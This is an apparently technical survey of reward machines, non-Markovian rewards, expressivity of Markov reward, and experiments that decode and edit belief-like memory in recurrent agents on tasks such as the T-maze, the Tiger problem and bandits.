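Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and F is the set of terminal states, which end the task. After each step, a labelling function L lists which events from a fixed vocabulary have just occurred. δᵤ takes the current machine state and this list and returns the next machine state. In the simple version, δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns a number, the reward. In the general version, δᵣ returns a reward function for the current machine state.

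Their running example is a robot on an office floor laid out as a grid. The robot collects coffee by stepping on a marked square, delivers it by stepping into the office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The machine for "bring coffee to the office without breaking anything" needs two states besides the terminal one.

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
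| u₀ | decoration | end | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee collected) | office | end | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | end | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward. A robot that visits the office first and the coffee second has received no reward so far and must go back to the office.

Because U is finite, a reward machine can only distinguish histories by patterns that regular expressions can describe. It can check whether the robot has visited a square three times, using one state per visit, but it can't keep an unlimited count. A goal that depends on accumulated reward may therefore need more than a reward machine. The bonus for a win directly after a loss needs only two machine states per lever, one for "the last pull lost" and one for everything else.

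### Making the reward Markov again

In the coffee task, the reward for stepping into the office is sometimes 1 and sometimes 0, so the robot's position and movement alone don't determine it. They do when combined with the machine state, so the enlarged problem uses pairs ⟨s, u⟩ as its states, where s is the robot's state and u is the machine's. An action a moves the robot from s to s′ with the usual probability, the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and the reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected discounted return in this enlarged MDP as in the original task. Ordinary learning algorithms therefore work without modification.

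A robot starts in the middle of a three-square corridor, with coffee on the left and the office on the right. Each step of delay multiplies the value of the reward by 0.9. The robot must go left from the middle before it has coffee and right afterwards, so a policy that always makes the same move there never earns the point. In the enlarged problem, ⟨middle, u₀⟩ and ⟨middle, u₁⟩ are separate states. Moving right from ⟨middle, u₁⟩ earns 1 immediately. The coffee square with u₁ is one step further from the reward, so it is worth 0.9, and ⟨middle, u₀⟩ is one step further still, so it is worth 0.81. If the robot went right first, the reward would come on the fifth move and be worth only 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

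In this construction, the machine state affects the robot's reward but not its movement. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this to speed up learning. When the robot enters the office without coffee, their algorithm also calculates the reward for the same step in u₁ and learns from that as well. This would give wrong answers if the stored variable affected movement, as having a key does when a door is locked.

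### Why the memories look alike

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes each machine state as encoding how far the agent has advanced towards its goal. A belief state is about hidden facts instead, but an agent updates both the same way, from the old value and the latest events. A network needs only one bit of memory to store which way the sign pointed in Bakker's T-maze, or whether it has collected coffee in the coffee task.

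The T-maze could also be a task about sequences. Suppose a designer removes the hidden goal and writes a reward machine that stores the sign and gives the usual rewards for turning with or against it. The agent receives exactly the same inputs and rewards as in Bakker's version. Two training runs, one on each version, would produce the same network if they started from the same weights and used the same random numbers, so inspecting the network's memory could not reveal which task the designer had in mind.

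Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train agents for environments in which both the next observation and the reward may depend on the whole history. Their agent keeps one memory state and updates it recursively, and training adjusts both the update rule and the choice of actions to increase reward. Their example is a chatbot whose memory might include the user's intent and the status of the dialogue. Training treats the intent, which is a hidden fact, the same way as the status, which is a record of progress. On a range of non-Markovian tasks, Kar and colleagues report better results than with methods that train the memory to predict future observations.

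### Displaying a fact and displaying a record

In the T-maze, the revealed-state test removes the need to remember the sign. A designer could run a similar test in the coffee task by fitting the robot with a lamp that lights up when the machine enters u₁. A robot trained with the lamp needs no memory either, because it can go towards the coffee when the lamp is off and the office when the lamp is on.

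This robot's reward still depends on whether it visited the coffee square. The lamp has only moved the record of that visit from memory into view, so it doesn't show that the robot has a state-based goal and was using the past only as evidence. An experimenter can see the difference by making the display disagree with the history. In the T-maze, the goal can be on the right even after a sign that pointed left, and a display showing it on the right is then correct. But if the lamp lights up before the robot has been to the coffee square, the display is wrong, and a robot that relies on it will walk to the office and get no reward.

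The test therefore has to change the displayed variable while keeping past events the same and the display accurate. This is possible when the variable is a hidden fact that past events only gave evidence of, but not when it is defined as a summary of those events.

### Rewriting one kind of goal as the other

For any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. If the policy chooses action π(h) after history h, the reward is 1 for that action and 0 for all others. This works for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, for one that obeys signs, and for a network whose memory is faulty. Richard Ngo (2019) similarly argues in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that if an agent's preferences can range over whole trajectories and not just states, any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, so we learn very little about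 behaviour by calling it coherent.

One can also redescribe a history-dependent goal as a state-based one. In the coffee task, treating the machine state u as a hidden part of the environment turns the problem into a POMDP with states ⟨s, u⟩, in which the agent sees only s. The agent's memory then counts as knowledge of a hidden variable, although an agent that has recognised every event is never uncertain about u.

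The Tiger problem allows the opposite change. A designer could remove the tiger and, when the agent opens a door, give it that door's expected reward based on the growls heard. Every policy would have the same expected return as before, because opening a door ends the round and the tiger's next position is random, so the actual reward gives no useful evidence for later rounds. An agent playing this game without a tiger would also pass the same-belief test, because growls affect its rewards only through the belief they would justify if there were a tiger.

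Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain what makes a goal expressible as a Markov reward. They begin with preferences over histories and assume the usual axioms of expected-utility theory, which guarantee a utility u(h) for every history h. If an event t follows h, the reward for t can simply be the change in utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history. But computing the reward may require remembering everything that happened. Bowling and colleagues need one more axiom to get a Markov reward. Placing an event t before two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that depends only on t.

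The coffee task violates this axiom if the robot observes only its location. "Enter the office" and "wait in the corridor" are each worth 0 on their own, so their values differ by 0. If "collect coffee" comes first, they are worth 1 and 0, and multiplying a difference of 0 by any factor cannot give a difference of 1. If the robot can also see whether it is holding a cup, entering the office with coffee and entering without it are different events, and a Markov reward function can reward the first without rewarding the second.

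Researchers can still learn something about goals from behaviour if they restrict the candidates. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) infers reward machines from an agent's behaviour in small gridworlds. In the basic coffee task, the method recovered the correct machine. In a version where strong coffee earned a reward of 2 and weak coffee 1, it learned both values but wrongly inferred that stepping on a decoration while carrying strong coffee puts the agent in the state for carrying weak coffee. A competent agent avoids decorations, so its behaviour probably provides little evidence about what happens when it steps on one.

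### When the redescription is legitimate

Whether the robot is holding coffee is a fact about the world, but a variable introduced by a mathematical redescription need not be. Someone could give the robot a cup without it ever visiting the coffee square, or could knock the cup out of its hand on the way to the office. Toro Icarte and colleagues' machine has no event for a spill, so it would stay in u₁ and give a reward of 1 when the robot arrived empty-handed. A robot that wants coffee to reach the office and one that wants to complete the sequence behave identically until the spill. After it, the first should go back for another cup, while the second should carry on.

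Whether an agent has walked in a straight line is harder to treat as a present fact. Imagine a building with a front door and a side door. An agent can reach prize rooms A and B from either door, but the straight path from the front door leads to A and the one from the side door leads to B. If A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, an agent that cares only about where it ends up should choose A from either door. If it chose A from one door and B from the other, no values for the rooms could explain its choices unless they were equal.

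If the agent also gets a bonus of 3 for having gone straight, then A is worth 5 and B is worth 1 from the front door, while A is worth 2 and B is worth 4 from the side door. The best policy is then to choose A from the front and B from the side. In the enlarged state diagram, "room A by the straight path" and "room A after a turn" are different endpoints, so the two doors no longer offer the same choice. If every state contains its complete history, paths never merge and an agent never faces the same choice twice, so the argument that exposed the inconsistency never applies.

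Whether the goal is state-based depends on when the agent receives the bonus. If the bonus comes as the agent walks through the door, it depends on the agent's current position and movement, so the goal is state-based. If it comes later, when the agent is standing in the room, two situations that are identical in the present can have different values, because whether the agent went straight can then be known only from a record.

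A goal about past events differs from a goal about memory, even if the agent's present memory always holds some trace of the past. Editing an agent's memory would satisfy it if it wanted only to remember walking straight, but not if it wanted to have walked straight.

The opposite error, treating a reward as history-dependent when it depends only on the current state, is just as easy to make. Rens and colleagues point out that rewards may seem to depend on history because the state description leaves out relevant features or the agent can't observe them. A researcher who left the cup out of the state, for example, would make this mistake about a simple delivery goal.

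### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) fix the environment, without letting the state grow, and ask whether a Markov reward can make every policy in a chosen set optimal from the starting state and every other policy worse.

One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. Suppose both actions in the first state lead to the second. Let x₁ and x₂ be the contributions to the return from taking action 1 or 2 in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ the contributions in the second. The acceptable policies have returns x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, while the unacceptable ones have returns x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs of returns have the same sum, so the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. A reward machine that records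 the first action solves the problem by giving a reward of 1 if the second action is different.

In another counterexample, an acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two policies produce the same events, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues consider this an unsatisfying consequence of defining goals by behaviour. This counterexample is weaker evidence that Markov rewards miss something people want from agents.

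Abel and colleagues' best-known example, "always move in the same direction" on a grid, partly shares this weakness. The acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. A policy that goes up in the starting column and right everywhere else also moves up forever from the start, so it earns the same return as "always up" without being in the set. If only the path matters, a Markov reward can sometimes succeed. For example, an agent that starts in the middle of the grid can be rewarded for moving outwards along each of the four straight lines, because its position then shows which direction it has been moving. The two-state example has no such solution, and Abel and colleagues show that a Markov reward also fails there when the goal is an ordering of trajectories.

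Inexpressible goals also arise outside specially constructed cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. Miura (2023) shows in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several Markov rewards together can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. In the two-state task, for example, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2, and an acceptable policy would need at least one of each.

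Adding memory to a reward also has limits. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that reward machines can express every evaluation of policies that Markov rewards can, but that neither can express some orderings of policies. Linear temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "eventually reach the exit", can express some of these. An agent that moves towards the exit with a tiny probability at each step will eventually get there, while one that never moves will not. The logic can therefore sharply distinguish two almost identical policies, whereas discounted rewards give them almost identical values.

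### Separate machines for rewards and transitions

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) studies environments in which both rewards and movements depend on events that the agent can no longer see. In the paper's example, an agent must collect a key, use it to enter a locked room, reach a toilet there, and then sit on a sofa in another room. It observes only which area it is in. Sitting on the sofa too early ends the episode without a reward.

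The smallest reward machine that predicts the rewards has two states, "toilet reached" and "toilet not reached". It doesn't record the key, because the key has no further effect on reward once the agent has reached the toilet. But an agent in the corridor needs to know whether it has the key, since that determines whether going up leads into the locked room or leaves it in the corridor. Wu and colleagues add a *transition machine*, which reads the same events but predicts the next observation. The current area and the states of the two machines together form a Markov state.

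Their algorithm learns both machines from recorded episodes, starting with the transition machine. It then adds that machine's state to each observation before learning the reward machine. This order matters when a hidden fact about movement looks like a rule about reward. Suppose the agent is rewarded for entering the locked room. Going up from the corridor earns the reward only after the agent has visited the key, so the reward seems to depend on history, although the cause is the locked door.

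On a 25×25 grid, the full method found a transition machine with seven states and a reward machine with two. Without the transition information, the reward machine had 15 states when learned from 10,000 episodes and 218 when learned from 1,000. Most of the apparent history dependence in the reward therefore came from missing information about the environment. A standard learning agent that received the current observation and both machine states converged to the optimal policy.

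The method was also much faster than two earlier ones. On a 4×4 grid it took 3.9 seconds, while the other two took about 5,500 and more than 6,000 seconds. On a 5×5 grid it took 56.1 seconds, and both earlier methods ran out of time. The new method currently requires deterministic environments, and it is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machines only if the data is informative enough.

Wu and colleagues' definitions assign variables to the transition machine or the reward machine by what they affect, not by whether they are hidden facts or records of progress. In Bakker's maze, for example, the goal's side is a hidden fact, but it affects only the reward because the episode ends as soon as the agent turns. The definitions would therefore place it in the reward machine, along with records of progress.

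### When more data does not help

In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) ask when data can distinguish two models of an environment whose behaviour depends on history through a finite automaton. The observations include rewards. If both models give the same probability to every history that a fixed policy can generate, no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between them, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1 after each observation.

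The smallest example is a variant of the T-maze with two actions, "wait" and "run". Under one model, the first observation is a cue that "run" later reveals again. Under the other, every observation is a fair coin toss. "Wait" produces a coin toss under both. A policy that always waits visits each of the first model's two cue states with probability ½, but its observations can't distinguish the two models. Waiting once, seeing "left", then running and seeing "right" would rule out the first model, because this history has probability 0 under the first model and ¼ under the second.

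Murjani and Patel's procedure, PEC, runs the two automata side by side and searches for a reachable pair of states in which some available action has different consequences under the two models. If it finds none that the policy can reach and test, it certifies that data from this policy can't separate the models. Otherwise it returns the situation and action that would separate them. Its results matched those of exhaustive checking on all 3,700 pairs of models they tested.

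The same mathematics applies to an experimenter studying an agent, provided that each hypothesis about the agent is a finite automaton. The experimenter's displays replace actions, and the agent's choices replace observations. No number of episodes in Bakker's maze will distinguish a goal-seeker from a sign-follower. The revealed-state test needs both a misleading sign and a visible goal, because neither reveals anything without the other. Murjani and Patel found a similar difficulty in a bandit problem where the experiment required two different actions in sequence. A search that chose each action by its immediate information gain failed to find the experiment, but a search over complete sequences succeeded.

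Some pairs of models make the same predictions for every possible sequence of actions, so no experiment using those actions can distinguish them. The two descriptions of the T-maze, one with a hidden goal and one that rewards obeying the sign, are such a pair as long as the agent can only walk and turn. Their predictions differ once an experimenter can do something new, such as move the goal after the agent has seen the sign. Even this can't rule out a reward for following the agent's own policy, because that reward can be extended to fit whatever the agent does in the new situation. But it predicts nothing until the agent has acted, so it is a worse explanation than a hypothesis that predicted which way the agent would turn.

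## Reading beliefs out of memory in mazes and the Tiger problem

Researchers can examine a network's memory directly to learn what it stores, which they can't learn just by watching the agent in Bakker's maze. They record the network's memory state after many histories, calculate the belief state that each history justifies, and check how closely the two correspond. Mikulik and colleagues did this for bandits, whose payout rates stay fixed during a game. Later experiments use mazes, where the agent must track its own position, and versions of the Tiger problem in which the tiger moves.

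### How much a memory state reveals

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks to estimate the return from each action after a given history. (The title's "hidden states" are the networks' activations.) During training, the agent mostly took the action with the highest estimate and sometimes explored at random. The researchers did not give the networks a belief state or reward them for forming one. They trained five recurrent designs, four times each: the LSTM, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), the simpler minimal gated unit, and two "bistable" cells.

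To compare memory with belief, they used *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. For a memory state m and a belief b it is

I(M; B) = Σ p(m, b) × log₂ [ p(m, b) / (p(m) p(b)) ]

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous variables. The result is zero if the memory state reveals nothing about the belief. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers, such as which side the goal is on.

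The researchers couldn't calculate the mutual information between memory states and beliefs directly for a trained network, so they estimated it with a second network that scores pairs of the two. Matched pairs come from the same history, and the others are shuffled. The second network learns to maximise the average score of the matched pairs minus the logarithm of the average of e^score over the shuffled ones. In theory this quantity can never exceed the mutual information, so raising it tightens the lower bound.

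The researchers used the T-maze with corridors of 50 and 100 steps, and a 50-step version in which each move goes in a random direction with probability 0.3. They also used Mountain Hike, in which an agent crosses hilly terrain and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, which is always negative, so it should reach the top quickly while keeping to the ridges. In Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also starts facing one of four directions and isn't told which. Exact beliefs are impractical to compute on this terrain, so the researchers approximated each one with a set of sampled positions.

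In all five settings, information about the belief and return rose together during training.

| Environment | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze with random moves, 50 steps | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Some correlation between return and information about the belief is unsurprising, because training would increase both even if neither depended on the other. Differences between designs are more informative. In the 50-step maze, the bistable cells had higher returns and more information about the belief than the LSTM at the same stage of training. But a design that learns faster in general would also show this pattern.

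In the T-maze without random moves, an ideal observer always knows where the agent is and which side the goal is on. The 50-step version has 102 combinations of position and goal side, 51 for each side, and the best policy visits them equally often. A memory state can therefore carry at most log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits of information about the belief. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

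The task requires only one bit, the direction of the sign. The agent's position accounts for the other 5.67 bits. A network that tracked its position perfectly but forgot the sign would still exceed 5 bits, yet it would turn the wrong way half the time. The total therefore doesn't show whether a network remembers the sign.

The networks also needed to track their position to estimate returns, which depend on the distance to the goal. Each step of delay multiplies the reward's value by 0.98, so the 4 points for the goal are worth about 3.9 from one step away and 1.5 from 50 steps away. Choosing the right turn doesn't require knowing this distance. Lambrechts and colleagues likewise note that estimating returns generally requires a richer summary of the past than acting optimally does.

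They also made some or all of the trained agent's actions random, to measure the information on histories the agent would not normally produce. This information rose during training even with fully random actions, but the memory state carried less of it as the actions became more random.

### What training removes

In another experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to the environment that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward or the rest of the task. The agent received a noisy reading of each variable at every step. An ideal observer could track these variables just as it tracks the agent's position, so the full belief state includes them.

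In both the T-maze and Mountain Hike, the networks' information about the relevant part of the belief rose during training, while their information about the irrelevant part fell. The main results are for the GRU, and the other designs gave similar results.

This decline in information about the irrelevant variables helps to explain why the belief can be read from the network's memory. A network that kept some trace of everything it had seen, as the untrained bandit networks did, could also reveal the belief, but it would not be expected to lose the irrelevant variables. The decline therefore shows that training made the memory more selective, keeping what helped to estimate returns and discarding some of the rest. This counts against the idea that a trained network's memory of the past is just a by-product of its design.

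Selective forgetting is weaker evidence about the agent's goal, because what counts as relevant depends on the reward. If a designer rewarded the agent according to the path that one of these variables had taken, training would favour a memory of that path. An agent with a history-dependent goal would also forget selectively, but it would keep different information.

The forgetting was also incomplete. With four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the relevant part of the belief, because four drifting numbers carry much more information than a position in a maze. In the T-maze, the memory kept changing long after the policy had become optimal, so the same network can behave identically at two points in training but store different things.

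### Networks that only predict reward

A network can also develop belief-like memory without choosing any actions. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained networks on simulated versions of experiments in which a mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always comes in Task 1 but fails to come on 10% of trials in Task 2. The mouse's actions don't affect the sequence, and the network is trained only to predict future reward, with later rewards counting for less.

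The hidden state in Task 2 includes whether a reward is still on its way. Suppose nothing has arrived by the time a coming reward would have had a 50% chance of arriving. The probability that the reward is still coming is then 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.82. It keeps falling until the last possible reward time has passed. A full belief state for these tasks has 25 numbers, one for each stage of waiting for the reward or for the next odour.

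Hennig and colleagues trained 12 GRU networks with 50 units on each task. They then found the linear combinations of each network's activations that best matched the belief, and tested the match on new trials. In Task 1 these combinations explained 61% of the variation in the belief, up from 38% before training. In Task 2 the figure rose from 41% to 67%. The training target was a single number, the predicted reward, so training did not directly require the network to represent all 25 numbers in the belief.

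A network can predict reward accurately without storing the whole belief in its memory. Even a network with two units could learn to predict accurately, but its memory resembled the belief much less than a larger network's did. In this kind of task, the predicted reward is a weighted sum of the belief's 25 probabilities, and a network can get the sum right without storing each term.

The researchers also froze some networks' recurrent connections at random values and trained only the final weights that turned activity into a prediction. With suitably scaled random connections, these networks predicted reward almost as well as fully trained ones, and the belief could again be read from their activity. Mikulik and colleagues suspected the same reservoir effect in their untrained bandit networks.

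The trained networks differed from the random ones in how their memory changed over time. In Task 2, where each step lasts 0.2 seconds, the ideal belief settles back to "waiting for the next odour" about 15 steps after an odour if no reward comes. The memory of the fully trained networks mostly followed this schedule. The memory of the best random networks took about 200 steps to settle, whether the last event was an odour or a reward. The ideal belief settles sooner after a reward than after an odour, and so did the memory of every fully trained network.

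Another task used blocks of five trials, with rewards ten times larger in some blocks than in others. The animal or network had to infer the current block from the rewards it had received. Between trials, the network's memory settled in a different place depending on the block, as a belief about the block should. But when the researchers left a network without input for much longer than any delay in training, its memory drifted to the same resting point whichever block it had been in. An ideal observer would still have remembered the block.

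These networks don't choose actions, so their dependence on the past can't reflect a preference about how events should unfold. Learning to predict reward was enough to make them depend on the past.

### The same returns from different memories

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of meta-trained agent on tasks with known optimal solutions. Both have a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow *bottleneck* layer of 4 to 16 units. The policy receives information about the past only through the bottleneck.

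In the standard agent, reward trains the whole network. In the predictive agent, reward trains the policy that reads the bottleneck, while the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learn only by predicting the next observation and reward. Training also penalizes the predictive agent whenever the contents of its bottleneck change from one step to the next, which discourages it from storing anything that doesn't improve its predictions.

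The tasks differ in what an agent must remember. One is a two-armed bandit with 40 pulls and fixed payout rates. In the dynamic bandits, each lever switches at random between two payout rates during a game of 300 pulls. In the simplest version, the rates are 0.1 and 0.9, and each lever switches with probability 0.1 at each step. The order of results now matters to an ideal learner, as the order of growls does when the tiger can move. If a lever is equally likely to start in either state, the probability that it is now in the good state is 0.66 after a loss and then a win, but 0.34 after a win and then a loss.

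In another version, the second lever switches with probability 0.5 at every step. Its past results then don't help predict its next one, so an ideal learner ignores them. If an agent favored this lever more after a win, it would be making an inference error or responding to the win for some other reason.

The Tiger problem also comes in static and dynamic forms. Growls are accurate with probability 0.8 or 0.7, and in the dynamic form the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step. The dynamic form with 0.7 accuracy is hard even for an ideal player. The probability that the tiger is on the left never exceeds about 0.92, however many growls in a row come from that side, because the tiger may have moved since the earlier ones. At that limit, opening the right-hand door is worth only about 1.7, even if the tiger doesn't move again first.

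The oracle bandit has 11 levers and lasts six pulls. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh, the oracle, pays less on average, but the amount reveals which lever pays 5. For example, a payout of 0.3 means it is the third. A player who starts with the oracle can expect about 25.6 in total, before discounting, compared with 14.4 for one who tries the other levers one by one without it. In the last task, an agent moves a cart along a track towards a goal hidden at one end. Its only evidence of which end is a noisy reward that depends on the cart's distance from the goal.

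Both agents came close to the optimal return in the static bandit, the dynamic bandits, the cart task and the easier Tiger problems. Only the predictive agent did so in the dynamic Tiger problem with 0.7 accuracy and in the oracle bandit. In the oracle bandit, the standard agent learned to pull the oracle lever first but didn't consistently use the information it provided.

Kuo and colleagues then compared each bottleneck with the ideal belief. They used the same kind of simulation test as Mikulik and colleagues, but with histories the ideal player generated. The table gives state dissimilarities in hundredths. "Network to belief" is the error in reading the belief from the bottleneck, and "belief to network" is the error in reconstructing the bottleneck from the belief.

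| Task | Network to belief, standard | Network to belief, predictive | Belief to network, standard | Belief to network, predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical levers | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
| Dynamic bandit, different payout rates | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
| Static Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Static Tiger, accuracy 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
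| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Hidden-goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

In the Tiger problems, the belief was, if anything, easier to read from the standard agent than from the predictive agent. The results varied a lot between training runs, so this difference may be noise, but it doesn't suggest that the predictive agent's bottleneck is closer to the belief. Reconstructing the bottleneck from the belief does suggest this, because the error was lower for the predictive agent in every row. That error rises when a bottleneck keeps distinctions that the ideal learner discards.

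To test how much the extra distinctions mattered for behaviour, Kuo and colleagues translated the ideal belief into a bottleneck state and measured how much the return changed when the policy acted from it. In the oracle bandit, this output dissimilarity was 12.0 hundredths for the standard agent and 3.3 for the predictive one. In the dynamic Tiger problem with 0.8 accuracy, the scores were almost identical, at 2.01 and 1.99. In the dynamic bandit with different payout rates, the standard agent did slightly better, with 1.15 against 1.39. The standard agent's bottleneck contained more than the belief in those two dynamic tasks, but its policy did about as well without the extra content. Near-optimal play therefore doesn't establish that an agent has a compact belief state.

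Even in the predictive agent, the representation is compact only at the bottleneck. The recurrent layer, which carries the network's memory forward, stayed far from the ideal belief in both agents. In the static bandit, its reconstruction error was 11.4 for the standard agent and 21.4 for the predictive one. The predictive agent's recurrent layer still stores details that an ideal learner would discard, but few of them reach the policy.

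The training penalty contributed to this. Removing it raised the error in reading the belief from the predictive agent's bottleneck from 0.08 to 24.4 in the oracle bandit, but made little difference in the dynamic bandit. Using reward to train the recurrent layer as well brought no further improvement.

### Does a compact belief generalise better?

Kuo and colleagues trained agents on the dynamic Tiger problem with an observation accuracy of 0.7, then tested them at 0.8 without further training. The predictive agent's return was −15.9, close to optimal, and the standard agent's was −25.6. They attribute the difference to the predictive agent's better representations. However, the standard agent had already fallen short of the optimum at 0.7, so it may have started the test with a worse policy.

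The returns are also weak evidence of how well the predictive agent used the growls. Each listen gives a reward of −1, episodes last 30 to 40 steps, and the paper discounts rewards by 0.95 per step, so an agent that never opened a door would score between −15.7 and −17.4. The predictive agent's average is within that range, so its advantage could come largely from avoiding the tiger. A record of which doors it opened, and after which growls, would be more informative.

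In another test, the agents learned oracle bandits in which the good lever was always one of the first five, then moved to bandits in which it was one of the next five. The predictive agent adapted faster, which is better evidence that it had learned something reusable, such as the rule linking the oracle's payout to a lever. But here too, the standard agent had never fully mastered the original task. A fairer comparison would use two agents that earn the same return in training and differ only in how compactly they store the belief.

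### A readable belief may not be in use

As the random networks showed, a decoder can recover a belief that the network never learned to compute. Decoding can also mislead in a trained network, because the decoder may be picking up something else that varies with the belief. In the Tiger problem with one decision left, opening the right-hand door is worth 110p − 100, where p is the probability that the tiger is on the left. If a network stored only this value, a linear decoder could still recover p exactly, and the network would wrongly appear to store the probability itself.

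A trained network can also hold information that a decoder can read but that plays little part in the network's choices. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) examines navigation models that turn images into movements. A decoder can read the target's direction from their internal states. The models used these states to decide where to turn, since replacing the whole final state with the one from a mirrored version of the same event produced 63% to 100% of the effect on the turn. Replacing only the decoded direction produced at most 4.8%.

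Variables related to goals and plans, such as the coffee robot's record of whether it has been to the coffee square, can be just as readable from memory as beliefs. An agent in a partly hidden world whose goal depends on its history needs both kinds of variable, because it has to work out where things are and remember what it has done. So finding a belief in an agent's memory doesn't rule out a goal about the past.

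### Changing the memory

To test whether a network uses a belief, an experimenter can change that belief inside the network without changing anything else. Suppose a Tiger agent has heard two growls from the left and is about to open the right-hand door. The experimenter finds the part of its memory state that tracks the probability of a tiger on the left and sets it to the value that represents even odds. If the agent acts on this belief, it should now listen again. A change of the same size in a random direction should have much less effect.

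The opposite change tests whether anything besides the belief affects the choice. The experimenter could leave the belief alone and replace the rest of the memory with its values after the same growls in a different order. If the tiger stays put, an agent that uses growls only as evidence should make the same choice whenever one action is clearly better. This is the same-belief test carried out inside the network, and it can show whether a trace of the order affects the choice. However, the experimenter must separate the belief from the rest of the memory, and the combined state may be one the network never reaches on its own.

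Kuo and colleagues' output scores come close to the first kind of experiment, because the policy acts from a translated ideal belief. The translation replaces the whole bottleneck, though, so the scores can show that the belief is enough for good play but not which part of the original state the policy was relying on.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, intervened more selectively on recurrent agents. In their maze task, the agent sees only the nine squares around it in a 10×10 maze. It plays several episodes in the same maze and keeps its memory between them. Once it has found a good route, it repeats the route and its memory state traces a closed loop. The researchers compared loops from many routes and identified the dimensions of memory that varied most closely with the route.

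They then put memory states from a successful loop into an agent that had not yet explored. When they kept only the route-related dimensions and randomised the rest, the agent followed the best route almost at once, and the typical time to settle on it fell from about 250 steps to about 50. When they randomised only the route-related dimensions and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared. The information in those dimensions therefore controls the agent's behaviour, which a decoder alone could not have shown.

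However, Li and colleagues matched the dimensions to behaviour, not to a calculated belief about the maze. The injected memory could represent where the walls and goal are, or it could encode a habit such as "three steps right, then up". An experimenter could tell which by blocking the route after the injection. An agent with a belief about the maze should take the next-best path once it sees the obstacle, while one with only a stored routine would have to explore.

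In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained simple decoders to read a recurrent agent's plans from its memory cells while it solved box-pushing puzzles. When they wrote the patterns the decoders had found back into the cells, the agent formed and carried out worse plans. So a variable that can be read from a network's memory, and that the network uses, may describe what the agent is going to do rather than what it believes about its surroundings.

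*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) report similar interventions on transformers, in which changing the network's beliefs shifted its predictions accordingly. Those experiments concern predictions, but an agent's choices also depend on its goals.

Changing what the agent sees is easier. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) added a description of the true state to the history of language-model agents, which corrected the beliefs decoded from them and raised their success rate. This resembles the revealed-state test and shows that the agents can use the information. But the description could have affected their actions without going through the decoded belief, so the result doesn't show that the belief caused the change in their actions.

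Even a clean intervention on memory can't by itself show what an agent is pursuing. If an experimenter reverses the stored sign just before the junction in the T-maze, an agent looking for the goal will turn the other way because it is wrong about where the goal is. An agent trying to obey signs will also turn the other way, because it misremembers the sign. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to add the revealed-state test and reverse the stored sign while the goal is in plain view. The goal-seeker should then still walk to the goal, while the sign-follower should change direction as before.

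## Reliance on the past in fully visible games

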